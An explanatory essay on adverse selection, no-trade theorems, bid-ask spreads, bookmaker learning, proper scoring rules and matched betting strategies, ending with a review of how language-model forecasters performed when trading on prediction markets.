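Suppose that, after the information arrives, it could become common knowledge that everyone wants a certain trade and that one of them would strictly gain from it. The traders could have signed a contract beforehand to make this trade in exactly those circumstances and otherwise do nothing. Whatever they later learned, the contract would be at least as good as not trading for all of them, and better for one. So a beneficial trade was available from the start, which contradicts the first assumption. The third assumption is needed because the contract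 might depend on the private information as well as on the state of the world. Traders who agree on how to interpret the information can average out that dependence without making anyone worse off.

Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a bet between two people, here called Ann and Bob. Ann wins a dollar from Bob if an event happens and pays him a dollar if it doesn't. The event is related to a signal between 1 and 5, and both know how often each combination of signal and outcome occurs.

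| Signal | Event happens (cases per 100) | Event does not happen (cases per 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |

Ann can tell only whether the signal is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}, and Bob only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Suppose the signal is 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, and Bob knows that it is 2 or 3, so each expects to win 20 times in 30. Both forecasts are calibrated, and two naive people would both accept the bet.

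But Ann can consider when Bob would accept. If the signal were 1, he would know it and refuse, because he would lose four times in five. So if Ann sees {1, 2} and Bob accepts, the signal must be 2, where she wins only a quarter of the time, and she should refuse. By the same argument, Bob should refuse whenever he sees {4, 5}. When Ann sees {3, 4}, she therefore knows that Bob would refuse at 4. If he accepts, the signal is 3 and her chance of winning is one half rather than two thirds, so she would decline if she disliked risk even slightly.

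The argument works only if Ann and Bob both follow every step. If Bob is naive, he accepts at both 3 and 4, so she learns nothing from his acceptance. Her forecast of two thirds is then correct, and she earns 33 cents per bet on average. The economist Milton Harris called the argument's conclusion the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's joke about never joining a club that would have him as a member.

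Results of this kind do not require traders to dislike risk. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* credits David Kreps and Jean Tirole with versions for risk-neutral traders.

People still trade, perhaps because they often don't meet the theorem's assumptions. A farmer who sells part of a harvest in advance is willing to pay for protection against a fall in prices. Somebody who loses a job may have to sell shares quickly. Traders may interpret the same report differently, or overestimate how much they know. A better forecaster can hope to profit from all these people, but not from a group that meets the theorem's conditions.

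Milgrom and Stokey also show that when the market reopens, prices can move to reveal everything the traders have learned, even though nobody trades. They then ask how information could get into prices if the people who have it don't act on it. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that they can't answer this under their assumptions, because they assume every trader can already calculate the new price. The objection doesn't affect the proof, but it makes the theorem a poor description of how real markets reach their prices.

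### Why a market maker quotes two prices

A market maker is a dealer who offers to buy from anyone at one price, the bid, and to sell to anyone at a higher price, the ask. The gap between the two prices is the spread. Glosten and Milgrom (1985) showed in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* that adverse selection alone can produce a spread, even if the market maker has no costs and makes no profit.

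In their simplest example, a share of stock is worth either $1 or $11. If both values are equally likely, its expected value is $6. A proportion α of customers are insiders who know the true value. The others trade for reasons of their own, and half of them buy and half sell, whatever the price. The market maker cannot tell the customers apart, and competition reduces its average profit on each sale to zero. It loses 11 − A when it sells to an insider at ask price A, and gains A − 6 on average when it sells to anyone else. The ask must therefore satisfy

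α(11 − A) = (1 − α)(A − 6),

which gives A = 6 + 5α. The same calculation for the bid gives 6 − 5α.

If a fifth of the customers are insiders, the market maker sells at $7 and buys at $5. Out of 100 customers, it would sell on average to 10 insiders, losing $4 on each, and to 40 others, gaining $1 on each, so it expects to break even on these sales. After a sale, the market maker will also value the stock at $7, because a customer's purchase raises the chance of the high value from 50 to 60 per cent. The market maker has no reason to regret either trade, since each price is a forecast that already accounts for the customer's choice.

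As trades gradually reveal the stock's value, the spread narrows. The market maker needs about 60 trades on average to become 99 per cent sure of the value if a fifth of customers are informed, and about 230 if a tenth are.

The market can also break down. Suppose the high value has only a 30 per cent chance, so the expected value is $4, and 30 per cent of customers are insiders. The other customers now respond to prices, and the share who buy falls steadily from half at $4 to none at $8. At an ask of $6, out of 1,000 customers, the market maker would lose $450 on sales to 90 insiders and gain only $350 on sales to 175 others. It would also lose money at every other price that attracted buyers, so it stops selling. If it also stops buying, nobody can learn from trades what the insiders know, and the market stays closed until the news gets out in some other way.

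Uninformed customers therefore bear the cost of adverse selection. Glosten and Harris (1988) write in *Components of the bid/ask spread* that market makers recover from uninformed traders what they lose to informed ones. But a higher share of informed traders can also narrow the spread. This happens in a model by Rosu, where traders can post their own offers instead of dealing with a market maker, if volatility and trading activity stay the same.

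### An offer from one of two predictors

Rischel also imagines two superintelligences, Omega and Omicron, that can predict both the election and how the learner will respond to any offer. Omega, like the better-informed people discussed so far, mainly wants money, so it looks for a bet that the learner will accept and lose. Omicron mainly wants the learner to believe something false, so it looks for a bet that the learner will refuse but that will push the learner's forecast away from the truth. The learner receives an offer without knowing which of them made it.

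If the learner would accept the bet, the offer probably comes from Omega and the learner will lose the bet. If it would refuse and update its beliefs, the offer probably comes from Omicron and the update will be a mistake. Rischel concludes that the learner should refuse the bet without updating, even though it will still believe that the bet is probably very good.

The advice to refuse depends on who else makes offers. Suppose that some ordinary people also offer the $20-against-$10 bet, whatever the result will be. Let o be their share of potential counterparties and m be Omega's. Omicron makes no offers to a learner that accepts. This learner's average gain per potential counterparty is

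20 × o/2 − 10 × (o + m)/2 = 5(o − m).

Refusing is therefore right only if Omega is more common than ordinary people, which is the same threshold of one half as before. A commenter called Dagon made a similar point by asking how likely the learner thought each predictor was to have made the offer.

The advice not to update has a stronger justification. If the learner refuses the bet but lowers its forecast for the first candidate, Omicron will make the offer when that candidate is going to win. If the learner raises its forecast instead, Omicron will make the offer when the candidate is going to lose. Omicron gains unless the forecast stays at 50 per cent. If it does stay there, the remaining offers come from ordinary people and carry no information, so 50 per cent is also the correct forecast.

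A learner that follows both pieces of advice turns down bets that would have earned it $5 each on average, because a learner that accepted them would also receive Omega's offers. The good bets and the bad ones come from different sets of offers, which makes this result less paradoxical than it sounds.

Another commenter, XelaP, pointed out that if Omega and Omicron are the only counterparties and predict well enough, neither would approach this learner, so the perplexing situation would never arise. A third, Jiro, doubted that such predictors could exist, because the learner might decide by simulating Omega and Omicron while they simulate the learner, and no program can determine for every possible program whether it will finish running. XelaP replied that the predictors only need to predict one learner, with high probability, and that real computers are finite. This removes the logical impossibility,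 but simulating a learner with as much computing power as the predictors might still take more computing power than they have.

### A bookmaker that learns from bets

A commenter called gwern compared Rischel's dilemma to one that bookmakers face daily. Bookmakers worry about losing to informed bettors, but they also want to see their bets so that they can correct the odds. So they let informed bettors stake only small amounts, and sometimes close their accounts.

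In *Dynamic Learning and Market Making in Spread Betting Markets with Informed Bettors*, Birge, Feng and colleagues (2018) studied a bookmaker who cannot identify customers who know more than he does. The bookmaker sets a line, such as a six-point winning margin, and customers bet that the result will be above or below it. A winning bet of $1 earns $1 minus a commission, and a losing bet costs $1. The best line is the median result, which makes both sides equally likely to win. The bookmaker knows only that the median is one of two numbers. Most customers have independent signals that are right on average, and bet on them honestly. One informed bettor knows the median and the bookmaker's method, and can bet as often as he likes.

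The bookmaker can update by Bayes' rule after each bet, as if every customer were honest. If they all are, the line approaches the true median exponentially fast, and the bookmaker's total shortfall, compared with a bookmaker who knew the median from the start, stays below a fixed limit. But if the informed bettor is present and the commission is low enough, the shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of bets.

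The informed bettor does this by bluffing. Suppose the median is either 0 or 1, results follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 1, and the true median is 1. The bettor first places a run of low bets, at a loss, until the bookmaker is nearly sure that the median is 0 and sets the line there. High bets now win 84 per cent of the time. The bettor then places six high bets for every four low ones.

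The bookmaker would expect about 50 per cent high bets if the median were 0, and 84 per cent if it were 1. The actual share of 60 per cent fits a median of 0 much better, so every ten bets multiply the odds in favour of 0, the false median, by about 4.3. For as long as the betting continues, the bettor gains an average of 68 cents on each high bet and loses an average of 68 cents on each low one. The average profit is 14 cents per bet before commission, or 11 cents if the bookmaker keeps 5 per cent of winnings.

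The bookmaker's mixture of hypotheses has correctly converged on the hypothesis that better predicts the bets, but the bookmaker's payouts depend on the result of the game.

Birge and colleagues propose an "inertial" policy that moves the line more slowly and counts every bet equally. The bookmaker keeps track only of z, the number of high bets minus the number of low ones. When z is positive, it sets the line so that, if the higher median is the true one, the chance of a result above the line is

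½ + 1/(r₀ + rz).

The formula treats negative values symmetrically. The constant r₀ puts the opening line halfway between the two medians, and r controls how fast the line moves. In the paper's numerical example, with a 10 per cent commission, r₀ is about 5.2 and r about 0.165. A lead of 50 high bets then moves the line from 0.5 to about 0.81, and a lead of 100 moves it to 0.88. By contrast, the Bayesian bookmaker would be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the median is 1 after ten high bets in a row.

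A bettor who places six high bets for every four low ones no longer fools the bookmaker, because the lead of high bets keeps growing and the line moves towards the truth. To hold the line down, the bettor needs at least as many bluffs as honest bets. A bluff followed by an honest bet returns z to where it started. The bettor gains only a slightly better line for the honest bet. Near the opening line, this is worth about 1 cent on a $1 stake, while the commission on the two bets is about 10 cents.

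Birge and colleagues prove that if r is small enough, the informed bettor does best by never bluffing. He bets honestly when the line is far enough from the true median and otherwise stays out, and his total expected profit is finite. The line converges to the true median with probability 1. The bookmaker's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of bets. This is roughly because the lead after t bets is of order √t, so the chance of a high result differs from one half by about 1/√t. The loss per bet depends on the square of that difference, or about 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over all the bets is roughly the logarithm of their number.

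The drawback of this protection is that the shortfall keeps growing slowly even if all the customers are honest. Birge and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no other inertial policy of this type can guarantee a fixed limit on the shortfall. Their guarantee also assumes only two possible medians, a public that is right on average, and a bookmaker that commits to its policy in advance.

The Bayesian method remains safe if honest customers bet ahead of the informed bettor often enough to interrupt him. If he can place at most K bets, the method's shortfall grows no faster than K, so the stake limits that gwern describes could let a bookmaker keep learning quickly from everyone else. But Birge and colleagues treat all bets as anonymous because an informed bettor can place them through other people. A limit on each account does little to stop someone who uses many accounts.

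## Turning a better forecast into profit at market prices

A learner that trades at other people's prices has to decide how many contracts to buy on each outcome. In one older kind of market, a simple rule gives an expected profit to anyone who forecasts better than the price. The largest exchanges no longer work that way, but Gu and colleagues show how to recover this guarantee in any market with enough liquidity. The bettor has to choose a scoring rule and a bet that matches it.

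### Automated market makers and order books

An automated market maker is a program that always offers to trade, using a formula to set its prices. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, built such a program from a proper scoring rule. The market displays a current forecast, which anyone may replace with their own. After the event, each trader collects the score of the forecast they entered and pays the score of the one they replaced:

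payment = S(new forecast, outcome) − S(old forecast, outcome).

A trader expects to profit most by moving the market's forecast all the way to their own. If their forecast is better than the old one under the market's scoring rule, they make money on average. Most of the payments cancel out, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the last forecast's score and the first's.

Traders can make the same moves by buying contracts. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* gives a 2016 version of the cost formula for the log score. For a yes/no event that starts at a price of 0.5, the total cost of the first x contracts is

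b ln(e^(x/b) + 1) − b ln 2,

where b controls how slowly the price moves. With b at 100, a trader who believes 0.6 buys about 40.55 contracts for $22.31, which raises the price from 0.50 to 0.60. The trader gains $18.23 if the event happens and loses $22.31 if it doesn't. These amounts are 100 × ln(0.6/0.5) and 100 × ln(0.4/0.5), the differences in log score. If the true chance is 0.6, the trader's average profit is $2.01.

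The sponsor subsidises this trading and can lose up to $69.31 (100 ln 2). *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes b as a subsidy whose maximum cost is known in advance. The subsidy is worth paying when few people want to trade, but once enough traders arrive, they can trade with each other.

They do this through a limit order book, a list of offers to buy or sell stated quantities at stated prices. A trader who wants to buy at once takes the cheapest offer to sell, then the next cheapest, and so on. The exchange Polymarket began with an automated market maker, which sets prices by formula, and later switched to an order book, which its competitor Kalshi also uses. Gu and colleagues explain that an automated market maker needs a subsidy in each of thousands of markets and cannot adapt to news after launch. Feil and Nendel (2026) point out in *Optimal Market Making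 in Prediction Markets* that traders can revise or cancel their offers in an order book, so prices can change without any trade.

In an order book, a learner can lose money by buying until the price reaches its own forecast, even if that forecast is more accurate than the market price. Suppose the true chance is 0.56 and the learner forecasts 0.60. The book offers 10 contracts at 50 cents and 200 more at 59 cents. The learner's forecast is more accurate than the price of 0.50 on both the Brier score and the log score. But if it buys everything below 60 cents, on average it gains 6 cents on each of the first 10 contracts and loses 3 cents on each of the other 200, for a total expected loss of $5.40. This can't happen with an automated market maker because its formula fixes how many contracts it sells at each price, whereas in an order book those quantities depend on what other people choose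 to offer.

### Where the profit comes from

The bet that Gu and colleagues propose depends on the shape of the scoring rule. Let p, q and t now be lists that give the forecast, the price and the true chance of every outcome. Every proper scoring rule comes from a convex (bowl-shaped) function G, where G(p) is the score that a forecaster expects if p is true. Let g(p) be the gradient of G at p, a list of its slopes with one entry for each outcome. If the truth is t, the expected score of p is

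S(p; t) = G(p) + g(p)·(t − p),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With two outcomes, this is a straight line that touches the bowl at p and stays below it elsewhere. No forecast can therefore expect to beat the true one.

The matched bet, which Gu and colleagues call the proper betting strategy, is

s = g(p) − g(q).

Each entry is the number of contracts to buy on that outcome, and a negative number means a sale. If the learner could trade any quantity at the displayed prices, its expected profit would be s·(t − q).

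The score gap, S(p; t) − S(q; t), is how much better the learner scores than the price on average. When t changes, the profit and the score gap change by the same amount, because s gives the slope of both. The difference between them is therefore the same for every possible truth, and the easiest case for finding it is t = q. Every contract then costs exactly what it is worth, so the profit is zero. The price is the perfect forecast, and the learner scores worse than it by

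D(q, p) = G(q) − G(p) − g(p)·(q − p).

This quantity is the Bregman divergence. The profit must therefore always equal the score gap plus D(q, p). Subtracting the liquidity loss that a large order incurs on a real exchange gives the full result:

expected profit = score gap + Bregman divergence − liquidity loss.

The divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price. It is never negative, but it does not guarantee a profit. A learner whose forecast is far from a correct price has a large divergence and a score gap that is negative by exactly the same amount.

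In an automated market maker, the divergence and the liquidity loss cancel. The trader who bought 40.55 contracts would have paid $20.27 at the opening price of 50 cents, but actually paid $22.31. The $2.04 difference is the liquidity loss, and it equals 100 times the divergence between 0.5 and 0.6. Only the score gap remains, so the older guarantee holds. In an order book, the profit can be larger or smaller than the score gap, depending on how many contracts are on offer near the displayed price.

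### A better Brier score and a losing Kelly bet

In Gu and colleagues' first example, an event has three possible outcomes, here called A, B and C. Both the learner and the market are badly wrong about it.

| Outcome | Forecast | Price | True chance | Contracts bought by Kelly with $1 | Contracts in the Brier-matched bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.8 | −0.32 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.2 | +0.44 |
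| C | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.4 | −0.12 |
| Average profit | | | | −$0.28 | +$0.14 |

With several outcomes, the Brier score adds the squared errors for each one. Measured against the true chances, the learner's total is 0.9176 and the price's is 0.98, so the learner is more accurate by 0.0624.

A Kelly bettor spends 64 cents of each dollar on A, 32 cents on B and 4 cents on C. On average, each contract on A loses 70 cents, each contract on C gains 70 cents, and contracts on B break even. Each dollar buys 0.8 contracts on A and 0.4 on C, so the bettor loses an average of 28 cents per dollar.

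For the Brier score, the matched bet is 2(p − q). It involves selling 0.32 contracts on A, for an average gain of 22.4 cents, and 0.12 on C, for an average loss of 8.4 cents. The total average gain is 14 cents. Of this, 6.24 cents come from the score gap and 7.76 cents from the divergence, which for the Brier score is the squared distance between forecast and price.

Gu and colleagues blame the Kelly loss on the method's assumption that the forecast is true. The loss can be explained more specifically with the log score, which matches Kelly betting. The learner's expected log score is about −2.73, compared with −2.09 for the price, mainly because the learner gave only 4 per cent to an outcome that happens 80 per cent of the time. The learner is therefore the worse forecaster on this score, so by the Kelly identity its wealth is expected to shrink. A fixed-size bet matched to the log score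 would also lose money (49 cents).

In a market without trading costs, a Kelly bettor makes money on average if its expected log score is better than the price's. Its expected log growth is positive, and the logarithm of average wealth is never below the average logarithm of wealth. The example therefore shows that a learner that beats the market on one scoring rule may still lose if its bet is matched to another, not that accurate forecasters generally lose by Kelly betting.

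### Betting on the largest disagreement

A trader might instead bet only on the outcome where the forecast differs most from the price. Gu and colleagues give an example in which the forecast is (0.61, 0.39, 0), the price is (0.10, 0.89, 0.01) and the truth is (0.05, 0.10, 0.85). The forecast again has a better Brier score than the price. The two differ most on the first outcome, by 0.51, so the trader pays 10 cents for a contract worth 5 cents. The Brier-matched bet buys that contract too, but it also sells the second outcome, which the market overprices by 79 cents, and gains 72 cents on average.

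A forecaster can also make money when it is less accurate than the market price. If a yes/no event has a true chance of 0.6 and a price of 0.5, a learner that forecasts 0.9 still gains 10 cents on average on each contract it buys. For the Brier-matched bet, the score gap is −0.16 and the divergence is 0.32, so the profit is 0.16. With Kelly betting, the same learner would stake 80 per cent of its wealth each time and typically lose about a quarter of its wealth per bet in the long run.

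Hubáček and Šír (2020) argue in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* that a bettor can profit by knowing only whether the price is too high or too low. The bettor has an advantage because the market maker must quote a price on everything, while the bettor can choose a side or stay out. In their example, the truth, the price and the forecast are three independent random numbers. The price and the forecast are then equally accurate, but the bettor picks the profitable side two-thirds of the time.

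That advantage depends on very inaccurate market prices. Someone who always forecast 0.5 would do even better against random prices, picking the right side three times in four. If events happen as often as their prices imply, such as 30 per cent of the time when priced at 30 cents, a forecast that adds no information to the price earns nothing on average. A bad forecaster can expect to profit only if its forecasts help identify errors in the market's prices.

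### Two theorems about matched bets

The first theorem of Gu and colleagues is the profit formula. It holds for any forecast, price and true probability, and for any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which only reporting the true probability gets the best expected score. If the divergence is at least as large as the liquidity loss, the matched bet makes an expected profit whenever the learner's forecast scores better than the price under that rule.

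The learner can make this condition easier to meet by shrinking the whole bet. In the order book with 10 contracts at 50 cents and 200 at 59, a learner that buys only the first 10 has no liquidity loss and gains 60 cents on average. The theorem guarantees only that the profit is positive, so a small order may earn too little to be worth the trouble.

The formula also holds for each actual outcome, so a learner can apply it to its record without knowing the true chances. Over many events, average profit equals the average score gap plus the average divergence, minus the average liquidity loss. This result requires the learner to bet more where it disagrees more with the price. Suppose ten events all have a price of 0.50. In nine of them, the forecast is 0.51 and the true chance is 0.45, and in the tenth both are 0.80. The learner has a better overall Brier score than the market. If it buys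 one contract on each event, its expected total loss is 15 cents. If it buys one contract for each percentage point of disagreement, its expected loss on the first nine events is 45 cents and its expected gain on the tenth is $9.

The second theorem is that any betting rule that differs essentially from the matched one will sometimes lose on average, even without trading costs, when the learner has the better score. Three kinds of difference do not count as essential:

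- scaling all the bets up or down
- buying an equal number of contracts on every outcome, since a full set costs a dollar and always pays a dollar
- differences that disappear as the forecast approaches the price

The last exception is necessary because a large disagreement produces a large divergence, so a slightly wrong bet can still succeed. When the forecast is very close to the price, the divergence is negligible, and the score gap is almost exactly the matched bet's profit. If another rule bets in a different direction, some possible truth makes the matched bet gain and the other bet lose. The other rule then fails because it loses money even though the learner has the better score.

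A bet on a single yes/no event can go in only two directions, and the theorem only requires the learner to bet on the side its forecast favours. The theorem is much more restrictive with three or more outcomes. Kelly betting and the log-matched bet become the same near the price, but the Brier-matched bet generally points in a different direction. So no single betting rule can protect both a learner that wins on the Brier score and one that wins on the log score.

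Gu and colleagues also prove that only strictly proper scoring rules allow such a guarantee. For example, one improper rule gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. If the price is 0.7 and the forecast is 0.9, the forecast has the better expected score under this rule whenever the true chance is above one half. A learner who knows only that the forecast scores better can't tell whether to buy or sell, because buying loses money on average if the true chance is 0.6, and selling does if it is 0.8.

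### Prices that are available when the learner trades

Because of the spread between buying and selling prices, the learner has to beat the price it pays. If it can buy at 52 cents and sell at 48, it should not trade when its forecast is between 0.48 and 0.52. Suppose the true probability is 0.516 and the learner forecasts 0.53. Its forecast is more accurate than the midpoint of 0.50, but it loses money on average if it buys at 52 cents. Fees make it even harder to profit. In tests on Polymarket data, *AlphaOpsBench* (2026) found that with a fee of 1 per cent, one version of a trading strategy had a negative median return although its mean return was positive.

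The theorems concern one bet against the order book at a single moment, but the offers may change before the learner's order arrives. Suppose that, in a large group of events, the price is always 0.50 and the forecast is always 0.60. The true chance is 0.75 in half of the events and 0.45 in the other half. The learner is calibrated and has a better Brier score than the price, and it would gain an average of 10 cents per contract by buying in every event. But if sellers can tell the two halves apart, they will cancel their offers in the first half. The learner then trades only in the second half, where it loses an average of 5 cents per contract.

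This is adverse selection again. The profit formula still holds for the trades that take place, but the learner's score gap on those trades is negative.

The guarantee also covers only expected profit. Kelly's gambler could maximise that and still go bankrupt. Gu and colleagues leave risk to later work. They also tried their bets with AI forecasters, on past markets and in a small live pilot.

Gu and colleagues describe two ways for a learner to keep trading on events that take weeks to settle. It can make a matched bet at each step and hold everything until the event. To profit this way, it must forecast the event better than the price does. Or it can adjust its holdings at each step to fit the latest forecast and price. It must then predict the next price better than the current price does, even if the next price is a poor forecast of the event.

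Both strategies assume that the learner's trades don't affect future prices, but other traders may react to them. Suppose a learner with a forecast of 0.60 plans to buy 100 contracts at 50 cents in ten equal orders. If other traders notice the first order and raise the price to 60 cents, the learner has no reason to place the other nine, and its expected profit is a tenth of what it would have been.

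## What happened when AI forecasters traded

Since 2025, several research teams have tested language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, both as forecasters and as traders. Most of these traders lost money. A trader's return depends on how accurate its forecasts are, which bets it takes, how much it stakes and what it pays to trade. Researchers can measure the effect of one factor only by holding the others fixed.

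Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested forecasting without trading. They gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, without any news or prices. On questions that resolved after June 2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, better than the score of about 0.216 for a constant forecast equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes. Some of the models had training data from after June 2025, so they may have remembered some answers. Even without that advantage, beating the constant forecast would not be enough to make money, because a trader has to beat the market price.

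### Training a model to be right more often

In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to classify the next day for Bitcoin as bullish, bearish or a period of consolidation. They gave it daily prices, trading volumes and technical indicators, and used reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct label. The trained model was significantly more accurate than the original version but had a lower cumulative return in simulated trading. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, put the return of the most accurate version at −14.8 per cent.

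Jang, Kim and Zhang blame the training objective, which rewarded a correct label equally whether it led to a large gain or a small one. A trader that correctly predicts the direction of nine daily moves of 1 per cent, but gets one move of 12 per cent wrong, is right 90 per cent of the time and still loses nearly 4 per cent of its money. A model can also become more accurate by recognising days of consolidation, when there is little to earn.

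Gu and colleagues cite this result as an example of a forecaster outperforming the market but failing to profit. However, the comparison was with an untrained model, which may have been much easier to beat than the market price. The result shows that higher accuracy can come with lower returns in a simulation with one asset.

### One dollar on every market

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, which collects live questions from Kalshi and prompts models for probabilities. The evaluation covers 1,367 events, three-quarters of them in sport, and 72,136 yes/no markets. Every model receives the same news reports and the current prices. A simulated bettor then puts one dollar on each market, choosing the side with the higher expected return according to the model's forecast. The table gives results and 95 per cent confidence intervals for the five models,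 out of 23, that Yang and colleagues highlight.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Paid back per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | $0.943 ± 0.042 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | $0.864 ± 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | $0.909 ± 0.101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 ± 0.007 | $0.883 ± 0.053 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | $0.805 ± 0.040 |
| Market price | 0.187 ± 0.006 | $0.899 ± 0.043 |

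Gu and colleagues report that every agent on this leaderboard lost money, although several beat the market on proper scoring rules. In this comparison, only GPT-5 has a better Brier score than the market, and its lead of 0.003 is well within the margin of error. All five models lost money on average, though the interval for Claude Sonnet 4 just includes breaking even.

The last row suggests how much of the loss was unrelated to the forecasts. When a forecast equals the price, the two sides tie and the betting rule picks "yes". A bettor that always used the price as its forecast therefore seems to have lost about 10 cents per dollar, through some mix of trading costs and overpriced "yes" contracts, compared with about 6 cents for GPT-5.

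The one-dollar rule also makes small errors on unlikely outcomes very expensive. Suppose a contract costs 2 cents, its true chance is 1 per cent and the forecast is 3 per cent. The forecast's expected Brier score is only 0.0003 worse than the price's, but a dollar buys 50 contracts, which pay back 50 cents on average, a loss of 50 cents. In another market, the price is 0.50, the forecast 0.60 and the true chance 0.70, so a dollar bet gains 40 cents on average. Across the two markets, the forecaster has a much better expected Brier score than the price but loses 10 cents on average. Prophet Arena has about 53 markets per event, so many of its contracts were probably cheap.

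### The same forecasts with different bets

Gu and colleagues applied several betting rules to an archive of 94,453 newer forecasts by 18 forecasters, some of which are the same model with different prompts. Each forecaster covered at least 600 resolved events on Kalshi and Polymarket. The researchers tested every rule on the same forecasts, outcomes, and buying and selling prices, so any difference in return came from which bets were made and how large they were.

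Five of the 18 forecasters had significantly better Brier scores than the market, by 0.003 to 0.008. The Brier-matched bet, which buys contracts in proportion to the gap between forecast and price, returned between 26 and 39 per cent for these five, and the 95 per cent interval for each return was entirely above zero. The table shows four of the five and two less accurate forecasters. Gu and colleagues report how far the matched bet's return exceeded that of every other rule, so the remaining columns are the matched bet's return minus the reported difference.

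| Forecaster | Brier lead over the market | Brier-matched bet | Equal bets on every market | One bet per question, on the largest gap | Kelly-like weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompt B) | +0.0076 | +38.9% | +8.6% | +8.8% | +14.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 | +29.0% | +2.2% | −19.3% | +12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 | +26.7% | +4.3% | −13.2% | +11.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.0028 | +25.9% | +5.8% | −32.9% | +17.6% |
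| GPT-5.5 (prompt B) | −0.0059 | +16.8% | +3.8% | −3.5% | +8.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.0339 | −6.8% | −3.5% | −16.9% | −2.3% |

Matched bets did best for the five accurate forecasters, but equal bets and Kelly-like weights also made money for all of them. For Gemma 4, which was much less accurate than the market, the matched bet lost more than either alternative. These results don't fully support Gu and colleagues' conclusion that matched betting is the only strategy that reliably turns accuracy into profit.

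Full Kelly betting bankrupted four of the five accurate forecasters and returned about 1,250 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the paper gives the Kelly stake as |p − q|/(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q is the price, whether the bettor buys or sells. With a forecast of 0.80 and a price of 0.90, the bettor would stake the entire bankroll on "no" under that formula, but only a ninth of it under Kelly's own rule. If the simulation used the formula as printed, the bankruptcies are poor evidence against Kelly betting.

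Two forecasters with the same average accuracy can get very different returns from the same betting rule. Gu and colleagues created four artificial forecasters with the same Brier score by moving market prices towards or away from the actual outcomes. The four differed in how far their forecasts typically were from the market price, and in how often they were right when they disagreed with it by a lot. When all four were less accurate than the market, the Brier-matched bet lost 30 per cent for one and 77 per cent for another.

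Wang and colleagues used the same approach to test selection and sizing separately. Their trading program, Raven-Agent, had made live decisions on Polymarket, and they replayed its archived forecasts under five policies. The forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would have scored.

| Policy | Trades | Return on stakes | 95 per cent interval |
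|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast above the price | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| The same trades, with stakes proportional to the gap | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 wherever the gap exceeds five points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| $10 on trades that pass Raven-Agent's risk checks | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| The same 42 trades, with a quarter of the Kelly stake, subject to limits | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

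The risk checks reject trades for reasons such as stale prices, low confidence or too much money on one event. With equal stakes, they improved the return by 6 points, which could easily be chance. Staking more on larger gaps had much larger effects, making results far worse across all trades but turning a profit on those that passed the checks.

The rule that lost 55.5 per cent closely resembles the Brier-matched bet that did well for Gu and colleagues, except that it fixes dollars rather than contracts. The quality of the forecasts probably explains the different results. The guarantee for matched betting holds only if the forecaster scores better than the price, and a forecaster that scores worse than a constant 0.5 is unlikely to do that. In one archived decision, the price implied a 35 per cent chance that crude oil would stay below $100 until the end of March. Raven-Agent estimated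 82 per cent, partly because the notes on the event page mentioned only oil above $70. A gap that large may mean that other traders are wrong or that the forecaster has missed some news.

The profit on the 42 trades is also fragile. When Wang and colleagues added 90 trades from an earlier version of the program, the combined return with equal stakes was 5.9 per cent, with an interval from −4.5 to +16.1 per cent. They could not test the sizing rule on this larger set. They also calculated their intervals as if trades were independent, although bets on the same news could win or lose together.

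### Four models at the World Cup

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, let four models choose their own bets. About a day before each of the 104 matches, the models searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, draw or loss, and staked up to $100 of virtual money. Winning bets paid out at published odds, based on the result after 90 minutes.

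The models agreed on the most likely result in 92 per cent of matches, and their probabilities for the first-listed team closely followed the betting market's. With the forecasts so similar, the large differences in return came mostly from how the models bet. The log loss in the table below is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss | Bets | Return on stakes | Share of bets against the market's favourite |
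|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.806 | 73 | −18.1% | 58% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.4729 | 0.814 | 55 | +8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.820 | 103 | +3.7% | 14% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | 0.803 | 104 | +10.3% | 5% |
| Market | 0.4688 | 0.807 | none | | |

The market had the best Brier score, while Grok and Claude had slightly better log scores than the market. But Claude lost the most money. It mentioned the odds in every forecast, then usually bet against the favourite and staked more when it was less confident. Both the choice of bets and the size of stakes varied, so the study can't show how much each contributed to the losses.

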